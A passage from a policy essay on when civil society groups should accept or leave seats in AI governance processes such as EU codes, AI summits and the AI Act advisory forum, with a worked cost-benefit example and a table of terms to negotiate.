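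A stronger code followed in June 2022, with 44 commitments, 128 specific measures and indicators for reporting on them. Several civil society groups and fact-checkers signed it. The pandemic and the Digital Services Act probably explain more of this change than the board does. The law, which the Commission had proposed in December 2020, gave the EU power to fine the largest platforms, so companies had a reason to accept commitments they had refused in 2018. Twitter left the code in 2023 but remained subject to the law.

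The board published a list of what the first code lacked, which officials could use once they had more power over the platforms. A walkout before September might have drawn more attention, but it would have left the Commission without a unanimous opinion to publish beside the code. The board also lost nothing by staying, since it never had a share in the drafting.

### Outside work on AI

Most work on AI from outside official processes doesn't involve a walkout. Campaigners write open letters and shadow reports, hold events alongside the official ones, and publish rival plans. These activities take fewer resources than years of meetings, but a group outside the process rarely learns who read its work.

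The Participatory AI Research and Practice Symposium took place in Paris just before the February 2025 summit. Bommelaer de Leusse and Noro report that it brought together nearly 300 academics, civil society experts and activists to share ways of involving the public in AI projects. A coalition that included the symposium's host, a policy centre at the university Sciences Po, also ran two public consultations to inform the summit. These consultations drew more than 11,000 contributions from citizens around the world.

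It is hard to trace any sentence of the Paris declaration to those contributions, because many of them would have supported themes that France had already chosen. The organisers also hoped to make the summit more inclusive and its outcomes more legitimate. A parallel event can therefore lend a summit credibility much as taking a seat can, particularly if the host can cite 11,000 contributions without saying what it did with them.

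The symposium has had more influence on how campaigners organise. It now supports the Citizens' Track on AI, a 2026 campaign to put citizens' assemblies at the centre of international AI governance. The campaign released a white paper around the time of the UN Global Dialogue in July, and on 31 July it sent out recommendations for the next session. By September it was designing a toolkit to help communities hold their own assemblies. The toolkit will have some value even if the UN ignores the white paper and recommendations.

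Rival policy plans have a harder task because they usually target a government that wants something else. In July 2025, a coalition including the AI Now Institute launched a People's AI Action Plan in the same week that the Trump administration published its own AI plan. The coalition could hardly have changed a document that was about to appear, and the administration favoured much lighter regulation. Such a plan may still help a later government, or a legislator who needs proposals at short notice.

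APC's *MAP-AI Open Letter* on human rights in AI governance had 80 signatories when it appeared in October 2026. The signatories want governments to base AI rules on international human rights law and not to use urgency as an excuse for closed processes. They oppose relying on one comprehensive treaty and a single global regulator, and would rather have the UN build agreement on a basic set of issues while the summits mobilise money and hold governments and companies to their promises.

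Two months is too short to expect any of this to appear in an official text. The signatories aren't entirely outsiders, because one of the letter's two sponsors, the Global Network Initiative, had already helped Swiss officials consult on the 2027 summit. If the Geneva declaration includes a way to check whether old promises were kept, the workshop will be at least as plausible a cause as the letter.

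In September 2026 a network of organisations that test AI systems published another letter, setting out minimum conditions for placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Two months later, OpenAI began placing outside evaluators inside the company through its embedded assessments. But Pielemeier describes the letter as partly a response to the industry's calls for outside scrutiny, so OpenAI may already have been planning the scheme.

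The AI Act's list of banned uses is probably still the clearest example of outside work influencing law. Campaigners and members of the European Parliament both pressed for it. As in Illinois, the groups did best where someone with legal power agreed with them. Pielemeier also found that the sponsors of the four 2026 letters had worked independently at roughly the same time, which makes it less likely that someone with that power will hear the same request from several groups.

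### Do radical outsiders help moderate insiders?

Campaigners often defend walkouts and street protests by saying that these tactics make moderate groups look reasonable, so officials become more willing to deal with the moderates. The tactics could also make moderates look less reasonable if the public judges a whole movement by its most extreme members. Social scientists call the more extreme part of a movement its *radical flank*.

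Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested this in two online experiments with 2,772 people. Participants read about one campaign group and then about a second, moderate one, whose description was the same for everyone. The researchers varied whether the first group had a radical or moderate agenda and whether it used radical or moderate tactics.

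In the animal rights experiment, the radical tactics included blocking traffic and dousing meat lorries with blood and entrails. In the climate experiment, activists damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones at employees' cars. The peaceful versions of both groups held marches and teach-ins.

| Average rating | First group peaceful | First group used radical tactics |
|---|---|---|
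| Support for the moderate animal rights group | 5.01 | 5.25 |
| Support for the first animal rights group itself | 3.94 | 2.99 |
| Support for the moderate climate group | 69.31 | 73.15 |
| Willingness to act for the moderate climate group | 48.88 | 53.13 |
| How radical the moderate climate group's tactics seemed | 19.14 | 14.94 |

In both experiments, radical tactics raised support for the moderate group by about 0.14 standard deviations, a small effect. In the animal rights experiment, they also lowered support for the group that used them by about half a standard deviation, over three times as much. The researchers found no sign that radical tactics reduced support for the wider cause.

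A radical agenda had almost no effect. The climate group that wanted to end all fossil fuel use within a year helped its moderate ally no more than one that wanted to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years. Simpson and colleagues suspect that ordinary people, unlike committed activists, respond more to what a group does than to what it says.

This matters for AI because most outside groups combine ambitious demands with moderate tactics. An organisation that writes open letters calling for a total ban on face recognition has a radical agenda but moderate tactics, and these experiments give little reason to think it makes an insider who wants safeguards more popular. Groups that physically block AI companies' offices come closer to what the researchers tested. Their own support would probably fall, and the results would not justify tactics such as throwing stones at people's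 cars.

The researchers acknowledge that their design favoured a contrast between the groups, because participants read about one immediately after the other. Later experiments had mixed results. *The Radical Flank* used fake newspaper articles about protests at a British university and against fracking in the United States. A radical flank increased support for the moderates in the university experiment, but lowered support for the radicals in the fracking one.

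All these experiments measured public opinion, whereas insiders mostly need to persuade officials. An official who reads submissions closely may notice differences in agenda that the public ignores. A ministry that expects a campaign for a ban may find safeguards more attractive, even if the campaigners only write letters. This seems plausible, but the experiments didn't test it.

Insiders and outsiders can also divide the work without relying on this effect. Insiders can pass on what they learn, if confidentiality rules allow, and outsiders can use it in their campaigns. This takes regular contact, which can make it harder for the groups to appear separate. Opponents can try to associate a moderate group with its radical allies, and a joint letter makes this easier.

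Global Witness and the civil society coalition divided the work in roughly this way after 2011. A similar division arose by accident in the EU's work on general-purpose AI, when Reporters Without Borders walked out while other groups stayed and published their objections. In the face recognition talks, all the privacy advocates who had attended throughout left together. Their joint exit made Bedoya's complaint about the "multistakeholder" label much stronger than if half had stayed, but it left few allies inside to argue over the drafts.

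### The case against leaving

The most immediate loss is information, and how much a group loses depends on what the organiser publishes. The US agency put its agendas and drafts online, so privacy groups could still follow the text after they left. A group that left the Council of Europe's treaty talks would have lost the updates that observers received after each drafting session.

Leaving also removes someone who might have stopped a text from getting worse. This argument for staying is strongest when critics have already won something that others want to delete. It was weak in the face recognition talks, because the advocates had no consent rule to defend. It was stronger in the drafting of the EU's code for AI models, where critics could defend an early duty to assess discrimination.

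A group that refuses a seat at the outset gives up even more information than one that walks out later. It can criticise the terms of the invitation, as the civil liberties groups that declined to join Axon's board did, but it can't report from experience what happened inside. The privacy advocates who walked out could tell journalists that companies had refused even the street example after 16 months of talks. But refusing takes almost no staff time, and the organiser never gets to use the group's name.

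Organisers may also fill an empty seat with someone easier to work with, as Axon seems to have done with its second council. This danger is greatest when the organiser chooses the members and few outsiders can tell the replacements from the people who left. It doesn't always happen, though. In the Kimberley Process, the groups that remained after two founders left still published harsh criticism of the New Delhi meeting, including its failure to agree even on whether to acknowledge concerns about Russian diamonds.

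A group that leaves is still affected by the result. Hirschman observed that parents can take a child out of a bad state school but still have to live in a society that the school helps to educate. Similarly, a digital rights group can leave the talks on an AI law, but the people it represents will still live under that law. The group therefore usually has to keep campaigning on the text, with fewer ways to find out what is in it.

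## When should a group accept a seat, and on what terms?

A group should accept a seat if the extra influence is likely to be worth more than the harm it risks by lending its name, plus whatever else its staff could have done with the time. As a formula, it should join if:

added chance of winning a change × value of the change > expected cost of legitimising a bad result + cost in staff time

Each part compares joining with staying out. If campaigners would probably have won the change without the seat, the seat contributed little. The chance of winning from inside should include indirect wins, such as when a group learns in a meeting that officials plan to delete a clause and warns a member of parliament.

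### A worked example

All the figures here are invented, and they exclude staff time at first. Suppose officials invite a rights group to help draft a voluntary code while a parliament is considering a stronger law on the same subject. The group wants the code to require independent testing, which it values at 10 on its own scale. It estimates its chance of winning this requirement at 0.30 if it joins and 0.15 if it campaigns from outside, so joining adds (0.30 − 0.15) × 10 = 1.5 in expected value.

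If the group joins, it still has a 0.7 chance of failing. Legislators might then settle for the weak code and drop the law, and the group thinks its presence would raise the probability of that by 0.10. It values the law at 25, so the expected loss is 0.7 × 0.10 × 25 = 1.75. This is more than 1.5, so the group should stay out.

A better term or a rival for the seat can reverse this:

| Situation | Gain from joining | Expected cost | Better choice |
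|---|---|---|---|
| No special terms | 1.5 | 0.7 × 0.10 × 25 = 1.75 | Stay out |
| The group may publish its dissent, which cuts the added risk from 0.10 to 0.03 | 1.5 | 0.7 × 0.03 × 25 = 0.525 | Join |
| Another group would fill the seat and supply 60% of the legitimising effect anyway | 1.5 | 0.7 × 0.04 × 25 = 0.7 | Join |

The argument that somebody else will take the seat if we refuse works only if the other group would lend its name without doing much of the arguing. If the replacement would also supply 60% of the added influence, the first group would gain only 0.6 by joining and lose 0.7, so it should stay out after all.

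With the right to publish, joining is better by 0.975. The group should still decline if its staff could do other work worth more than that, which is quite possible if it has only one policy officer.

The example also assumes that winning the testing clause removes the danger to the law, which often isn't true. If legislators would be just as likely to drop the law for a code that includes the clause, the expected loss is 0.10 × 25 = 2.5 whether or not the group wins it. Groups with small demands have the most reason to worry about this, because they can get everything they asked for and still help defeat a better law.

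### Which estimates matter most?

This table takes the case with no special terms and changes one estimate at a time:

| Estimate | Value in the example | Joining becomes the better choice |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning from inside | 0.30 | Above 0.32 |
| Chance of winning from outside | 0.15 | Below 0.125 |
| Value of the change | 10 | Above 11.7 |
| Added risk that the weak code displaces the law | 0.10 | Below 0.086 |
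| Loss if it does | 25 | Below 21.4 |

The decision depends most on the chance of winning from inside, because a higher chance both raises the gain and makes failure less likely. A change of two percentage points in that chance is enough to change the decision, and no group can estimate its own influence that precisely. It would therefore be a mistake to refuse a seat just because 1.75 is more than 1.5.

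In this example, if the group can publish its dissent, joining stays the better choice until its chance of winning from inside drops to about 0.21. That result deserves more trust because it holds even if the group's estimate of its chance is much too high. The right to publish is worth as much as raising that chance from 0.30 to about 0.40, and a group can usually find out before joining whether it will have that right.

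Groups probably overestimate their chances of influencing the outcome from inside the process, because friendly officials make a meeting feel productive. The organiser's record is a better guide, and a group can check how many requests from earlier participants reached the final text, excluding those the organiser already favoured. A group may also underestimate its chances of influencing the outcome from outside, especially if the person making the estimate would get the seat. That estimate should assume the campaign the group would actually run with the time it saved by declining.

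A group can easily underestimate or overestimate the added risk. Its allies know its views, so its staff may find it hard to imagine anyone mistaking attendance for approval, but a legislator in another country could easily do so. A small group might also wrongly assume that its name sways people who have never heard of it. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether attendance alone sways the public, so a wide range is more honest than a single figure.

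The loss of 25 applies only if someone might realistically adopt a stronger rule. A group that compares a code with its ideal law will overstate the loss if no legislature would have passed that law. Summit declarations seldom compete directly with legislation. Codes and technical standards are more dangerous because companies can use them to show that they comply with the law, and legislators may see no need for further rules.

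Writing the estimates down before the first meeting helps, as does asking an ally with no seat to make its own. Some groups will reject the exercise altogether. Members who think a technology is categorically wrong may refuse to help regulate it regardless of the estimates, and the formula doesn't account for that objection.

### Eight terms and the objections to them

| Term | What it protects against | What an organiser might object |
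|---|---|---|
| A right to put items on the agenda | Spending a year on the details of something the group wanted to ban | Members will raise matters outside the body's remit |
| The same drafts and meetings as companies | Officials settling the text in another room | Companies won't discuss trade secrets in front of critics |
| Written replies to proposals | Officials dropping advice without deciding to reject it | Officials lack the time, and lawyers may use the replies in court |
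| Freedom to publish | Observers taking silence for approval | Nobody makes concessions in public |
| Payment for time | Small groups staying away or neglecting other work | Payment is expensive and compromises critics |
| Control over use of the group's name | The organiser presenting attendance as support | The public should know who took part |
| A review date | Staying on out of habit | Changes of membership disrupt the work |
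| Exit conditions fixed in advance | Accepting each setback because it is only slightly worse than the last | The group is issuing an ultimatum |

If organisers object to a term, a narrower version will often meet the objection. They could let any five members add an agenda item within the body's remit. They could hold separate sessions for real trade secrets and publish the subjects discussed. Officials who receive 300 submissions could group similar proposals and answer each set once.

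The objection to publishing is more serious, because negotiators do speak more freely in private. But a group can promise not to reveal who said what and still dissent, as long as it keeps the right to state its own position and criticise the draft.

Cost is a weak reason for the organizers of a large event to refuse to fund delegates' travel. Assuming it cost 3,000 francs to bring each delegate to the 2027 summit in Geneva, 50 delegates would cost 150,000 francs, or 2.5% of the budget that ICTjournal reports. But travel money doesn't cover the weeks of preparation, which a group may find harder to afford than the flight.

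The worry about independence is better founded, but officials would have little room to reward agreement if every non-commercial member received the same published fee, fixed for the whole term.

Control over how the organiser uses the group's name should be the easiest term to grant. The organiser can publish a full list of participants with a line stating that participation doesn't imply agreement, and check with the group before describing its involvement in any other way. This takes almost no effort, so a refusal suggests the organiser wants to imply agreement that doesn't exist.

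A group can record a review date and exit conditions in its own board minutes without anyone's permission. The conditions should be events that outsiders could verify. For example, the group might leave if its main demand hasn't been on any agenda by the second draft, or if the organiser claims the group's support and won't correct the claim. Publishing the conditions makes the group's threat to leave more credible, but it also shows the organiser how much it can do before the group leaves.

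With the same invented figures, suppose a review halfway through lets the group recognise 60% of the cases in which it is going to lose, and leaving publicly cuts the added risk in those cases from 0.10 to 0.02. The expected harm falls to 0.7 × (0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.10) × 25 = 0.91, which makes joining worthwhile even if the group can't publish dissent while it is a member.

This assumes that the group never leaves a process it would have won and that it leaves when it should. After a year of work, its staff will want to give the process one more chance, so it makes sense to set the exit conditions early. The aim is mainly to protect the group's reputation, because walkouts from government-run processes have seldom changed the text.

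### What the published standards cover

Groups can take some of their terms from the São Paulo Multistakeholder Guidelines, a set of 13 guidelines and 12 process steps. They came out of NETmundial+10 (2024), an April 2024 conference on how to run internet governance and digital policy. More than 700 people from governments, companies, civil society, universities and the technical community took part, in person or online, after a consultation that drew 154 written contributions. The guidelines aren't binding, but the participants meant them partly as a way to assess processes that are multistakeholder "only by their name".

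Under the first guideline, organisers should be mindful of differences in power and give participants the information, resources and skills they need. According to CircleID's *São Paulo Multistakeholder Guidelines* (2024), the outcome can be "superficial at least and manipulative at worst" if trillion-dollar companies and marginalised communities sit at the same table and nobody addresses the imbalance of power.

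*From Delhi to Geneva* applies similar ideas to AI. The Global Network Initiative and the Centre for Communication Governance, a research centre at National Law University Delhi, wrote this list of ten recommendations at the end of the New Delhi summit in February 2026. The two organisations want outsiders to have a structured role in both agenda-setting and drafting, through working groups, steering committees or expert advisory groups.

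Staff at the Centre for Communication Governance in Delhi later set out more detailed terms in a submission to the UN Global Dialogue. They proposed quotas for civil society and academic organisations, dedicated time for different kinds of participant to talk to each other, and a published "zero draft", a first full text on which anyone can comment. They also wanted a record of who had the chance to speak and for how long. Such a record would have been useful at the first Dialogue, where the programmes show only how long the sessions lasted.

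| Term | São Paulo guidelines | Global Network Initiative and Delhi centre |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda rights | Contributions from the agenda-setting phase onwards | A steering committee or advisory group, with working groups |
| Equal access | Participation on an "equal footing", with full information about the process | Shared sessions, quotas and a zero draft |
| Written replies | Reasons for how organisers treated the inputs | An explanation of how organisers "considered or rejected" input |
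| Freedom to publish | Organisers document dissenting views | Not covered |
| Payment for time | Resources in general, but no pay | Travel and visa support only |
| Use of a group's name | Not covered | Not covered |
| Review | Organisers monitor the process and adapt it | Surveys after the event; a check on past commitments |
| Exit conditions | Not covered | Not covered |

The standards give good guidance on handling contributions but poor guidance on how a group can protect itself, probably because they describe how a well-meaning organiser should run a process. A group most needs control over the use of its name, and conditions for leaving, when the organiser turns out not to be well-meaning.

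The gaps may also reflect who wrote or endorsed the texts. Governments and companies helped write the São Paulo text. The Global Network Initiative's 125 members, who endorsed the Delhi centre's submission, include companies and investors as well as rights groups. A list acceptable to all of them is unlikely to include advice on when civil society should walk out.

Having dissent recorded is also weaker than being free to publish it. If the organiser keeps the record, the organiser chooses how the dissent is worded and when it appears. A dissent that appears a month after the final text will reach few of the people who relied on that text.

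### Which terms have AI bodies granted?

EU bodies have some of the clearest rules on dissent. The European Commission's *horizontal rules on the creation and operation of Commission expert groups* (2016) let members of any such group attach a dissent after a vote, as the EU's AI ethics experts could. The rules also cover advisory bodies created by EU legislation, unless that legislation says otherwise, so they should also apply to the AI Act's advisory forum. A forum member who disagrees with a draft opinion should ask for a vote so that they can attach a dissent.

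The right to publish dissent won't help non-profit organisations win votes in the forum, but it could matter a good deal because they hold only about a fifth of the seats and a simple majority decides a vote under the general rules. When the Commission adopted the rules, Corporate Europe Observatory complained in *The Commission's new rules on Expert Groups* (2016) that the rules left big business free to dominate the groups and steer policy. The European Ombudsman was more positive, and welcomed both this right and the requirement for "meaningful and complete" minutes.

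The rules give weaker protection to free speech in general. Members have a duty of professional secrecy, although the Commission must publish agendas, minutes and participants' submissions unless a legal exception applies. A group could reasonably ask for written confirmation that the duty doesn't stop it from criticising a draft in public.

WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works with video, belonged to one of the working groups for the EU's code on AI-generated content. It publicly called for stronger transparency standards while the code was still being drafted.

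Access to meetings also seems to have improved in that process. The European Commission held the first workshops on 17 and 18 November 2025, with AI providers and civil society in the same sessions, and invited written input for the first draft. For the earlier code on general-purpose AI, providers had met the chairs separately before anyone had a text. Joint workshops don't rule out private meetings, but they let rights groups hear some of the companies' arguments in time to answer them.

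Payment mostly goes to individuals. Under its 2016 rules, the European Commission may refund travel for expert groups. It pays for time only in exceptional cases, at up to €450 a day, and only to people who serve in a personal capacity. CEPIS's *European Commission Seeks Experts for New AI Scientific Panel* describes paid places of this kind on the panel of scientists that advises on the AI Act. An organisation that sends an employee to an expert group gets nothing for their time. At €450 a day, two days a week over a 46-week year would come to €41,400, which could cover much of a junior salary. Axon paid its board members about $15,000 a year and was unusual among the companies in disclosing its rates.

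The co-chairs of the UN Dialogue asked governments, companies and others to consider contributing money or travel support for participants from developing countries. This helps people attend, but a group that campaigns against a company should find out who is paying for its travel. The Global Network Initiative and the Delhi centre brought close to 50 academics and civil society leaders to New Delhi for the February summit, so the host took credit for some participation that depended on outside organisers.

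Outside participants have usually had only partial control over the agenda. France put outsiders on a steering committee, and a non-profit centre largely set the agenda of Axon's board. The AI Act provides for its advisory forum to give opinions only on request. But Article 67, as published by the European Commission, also lets the forum invite outside experts to its meetings and set up sub-groups, and members could use these powers to raise a neglected subject.

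No AI body seems to have promised a written reply to every proposal. The Council of Europe came fairly close during its treaty talks, when it offered observers the reasons for changes to the text after each drafting session. No AI body seems to have let groups control how it uses their names, either. Google and OpenAI appointed people as individuals, which gives the appointees' employers some protection but does not help an organisation that takes a seat itself.

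Fixed terms can serve as review dates. Members of the AI Act's forum serve for two years and can renew once, so each group has to decide at least once whether to continue. AI summits offer nothing similar. Hickok and colleagues point out that the summits have no secretariat and no transparent way of choosing the next host. Groups that win conditions from Switzerland for 2027 will probably have to negotiate them again with the next host.

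Groups have to set their own exit conditions, but those conditions are easier to apply when the organiser has made a written promise, such as Axon's commitment to consult its board.

A group that asks for all eight terms on its own may lose its place to a less demanding one. This is less likely when groups ask together, because officials would have to refuse all of them. For example, before the AI Act's forum adopted its rules of procedure, ECNL coordinated a group of human rights organisations and public-interest researchers and sent the Commission recommendations on their behalf.

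If an organiser will grant only one term, freedom to publish is probably the best choice. The group can then tell the public when officials ignore its proposals, meet companies privately or misuse its name, which makes up for some of the missing terms. The main exception is a group giving technical advice on something dangerous to disclose, such as an unpatched security flaw. It may have to keep the flaw secret, but it can still insist on the right to say publicly that it disagreed with the decision.
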